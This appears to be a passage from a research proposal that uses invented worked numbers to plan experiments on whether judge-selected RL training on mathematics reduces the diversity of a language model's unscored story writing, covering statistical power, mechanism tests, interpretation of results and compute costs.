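All the results in this worked example are invented. They show semantic diversity (SBERT) averaged over five runs of each kind, after training on mathematics.

| Task | Random choice | Judge's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (scored) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 39% |
| Stories (unscored) | 0.51 | 0.43 | 16% |

The carry-over ratio is 16% / 39%, or 0.40. The baseline is the random-choice model rather than the model before training, because training on random answers may itself have some effect. If stories had scored 0.54 before any training, a before-and-after comparison would put the loss caused by the judge at 20%.

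Suppose that repeated runs of the same kind have a standard deviation of 0.02. With five runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.02²/5 + 0.02²/5) ≈ 0.013

The difference of 0.08 on stories is more than six times its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.11. If results on mathematics vary as much between runs as those on stories, and the errors on the two tasks are independent, the interval for the ratio is roughly 0.25 to 0.55. Five runs would therefore be enough to show that the effect exists, but not to measure it precisely.

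Sampling more stories from a single run cannot replace the repeats, because it improves the estimate of that run's diversity without showing how much another run would differ. Yin and colleagues repeated only one of their settings, with two seeds, and found differences of up to 2.1 points on most tests and 4 points on one. No comparable figure exists for story diversity in this design, so a pilot should check whether 0.02 is realistic.

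Showing no carry-over would take more runs than showing a large effect. Researchers first have to decide how small an effect counts as none. A ratio of 0.1 is a reasonable limit. In this example, that is a loss of about 4% on stories, or 0.02 in SBERT diversity, when the scored task has lost 39%. A loss below that limit would rarely matter to someone asking for story ideas, but it could build up over many rounds of training.

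We can conclude that the effect is negligible only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.02 and 0.02. With five runs of each kind, the interval would extend about 0.024 on either side of the observed difference, so even an observed difference of zero would be inconclusive. With about 18 runs of each kind, there would be an 80% chance of concluding that the effect is negligible if the true difference were zero.

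Pairing the runs could reduce that number. Each judge's-choice run would share its starting weights, sampled solutions and order of problems with one random-choice run. If the two scores in a pair had a correlation of 0.5, about 10 pairs would be enough.

### Testing what carries the effect

If stories narrow, four further tests could help explain why. Each compares the judge's-choice model with its random-choice control under changed conditions, because a change that makes both models' stories more varied is not evidence about the judge's effect.

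Removing a familiar chat template also makes a prompt look unlike the training data, which complicated the results of Yun and colleagues. A better test would first teach the model two equally common templates, then use only one of them for judged mathematics. If the gap in story diversity were 0.08 in that template and 0.01 in the other, the template would be acting as a trigger. Equal gaps would mean that the narrowing doesn't depend on the template.

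If the judge has only made the model more confident everywhere, a change in temperature should account for the lost variety. An experiment could test this by lowering the control's temperature until its next-token entropy on stories matches the judged model's. If the control's story diversity then falls from 0.51 to about 0.43, greater confidence is enough to explain the loss. If it falls only to 0.50, most of the loss has another cause. Lowering the control's temperature avoids a problem with raising the judged model's, which could produce nonsense, as it would have with the untuned models that Zhang and colleagues studied.

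**Penalising drift on unscored prompts.** During mathematics training, researchers could add a forward KL penalty on a separate set of story prompts to discourage the model from abandoning stories it used to write. They would then measure diversity on new story prompts and on brainstorming, which the penalty does not cover. The penalty could block several causes of narrowing at once, so it cannot identify the cause by itself. But if it preserves variety in stories without reducing the gain in mathematics, the narrowing is an avoidable side effect. If brainstorming also stays varied, the protection has spread through the shared weights.

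Two judges could score the same news summaries for training, one favouring vivid detail and the other plain statement. The test would be how training changes the stories a model writes, which neither judge scored. If the model applies the style it learned from summaries to stories, the stories should move towards each judge's preference. If training causes a general loss of variety, the stories should change in much the same way under both judges.

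Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of the control's stories open by describing a scene. If the figure after training is 60% with the vivid judge and 20% with the plain one, half the difference between the judged models is 20 points and their average is still 40%, so the whole effect follows the judges' tastes. If the figures are instead 60% and 56%, half the difference is only 2 points, but their average is 18 points above the control's, so most of the change comes from something the two runs share.

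*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used paired runs of this kind with judges that preferred different animals. The trained models wrote only invented syllables or numbers, yet their preferences shifted towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, judge and material. The shift common to both runs had a standard deviation 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the effect of the judge's taste, so comparing one trained model with its starting point could easily have hidden that effect. Kim and Choi measured preferences, not diversity, and did not establish an effect in most combinations. Failing to find a judge's taste in stories would therefore be weak evidence that tastes never spread.

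### What each result would show

The 4% limit in the table assumes that the scored task has lost about 39% of its variety, as in the worked example. If the loss were different, the limit would be a tenth of it.

| Result, compared with random choice | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The scored task narrows by less than about 15% | The judge caused too little narrowing for a useful test of carry-over, so selection should be stronger |
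| The scored task narrows clearly, and the 90% interval for stories lies within 4% of no change | Any carry-over to stories is too small to count for this model and judge |
| The interval for stories includes zero but extends beyond 4% | The experiment needs more runs |
| Stories clearly lose more than 4%, and the loss grows with stricter selection | Narrowing caused by the judge has spread to stories |
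| Both versions lose the same amount from the starting model | Further training narrows stories, but the judge's choices do not add to it |
| Stories narrow overall, but not among those above the quality threshold | Training has mainly removed poor stories |
| New mathematics problems and programs narrow, but stories do not | Narrowing spreads between related tasks only |
| Stories clearly become more than 4% more varied | The judge's choices on mathematics have increased variety elsewhere |

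The result could fall between two rows. For example, an interval from 1% to 7% would be good evidence that some narrowing had spread, but not that enough had spread to matter.

A study of diversity should repeat its main comparisons on other models, as Yin and colleagues did with a larger Qwen model and a Llama model, because a clear result for one model would not settle the question for all models. Diversity loss that does not spread to unscored tasks in a small model might still spread in a larger one, or after thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

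### What researchers can do now

The 13 Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied are public, and so is the study's code, so several checks require only new samples or another look at old ones. Researchers could have each model write 16 stories for each of 500 prompts, or 104,000 stories in all, and count the different openings, settings and endings. This would show whether the RL-Zero models lost variety even though their SBERT scores didn't change. Researchers could also read the Alpaca answers to see whether training on code removed a few stray responses or made most answers alike.

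Measuring story diversity at the public checkpoints from RL-Zero-Code's 2,400 training steps would show whether it falls steadily or only fluctuates. Lowering the base model's temperature until its entropy matches that of each trained model would provide a first test of sharpening. *Where and What to Reward?* measured quality, but anyone with access to its models could also measure diversity by sampling 16 answers to each of AlpacaEval's 805 requests, or 12,880 answers per model.

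None of these checks can isolate the judge's effect, because the released RL-Zero models have no random-reward controls and most kinds of reward have only one run. The control, the repeated runs, the two templates and the swapped judges all need new training.

The compute needed depends heavily on the model and the task. Each of Yin and colleagues' training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model took 20 to 27 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). Maniparambil and colleagues tested only one base model because long puzzle solutions made full training runs compute-intensive, and tried other ways of encouraging diversity in smaller pilots.

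The smallest useful experiment would compare five judge's-choice runs with five random-choice runs. If best-of-N training took about as much compute per run as the training by Yin and colleagues, this would take 200 to 270 GPU-hours, or little more than a day on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten pairs of runs, enough to rule out a ratio of 0.1 under the assumptions above, would take 400 to 540 GPU-hours. A broader study could have the judge score mathematics, news summaries and stories in turn, with five runs each of random choice, best-of-4 and best-of-16 for every task. Those 45 runs would take 900 to 1,215 GPU-hours, or five to six days on the same machine, not counting sampling and assessing the answers.
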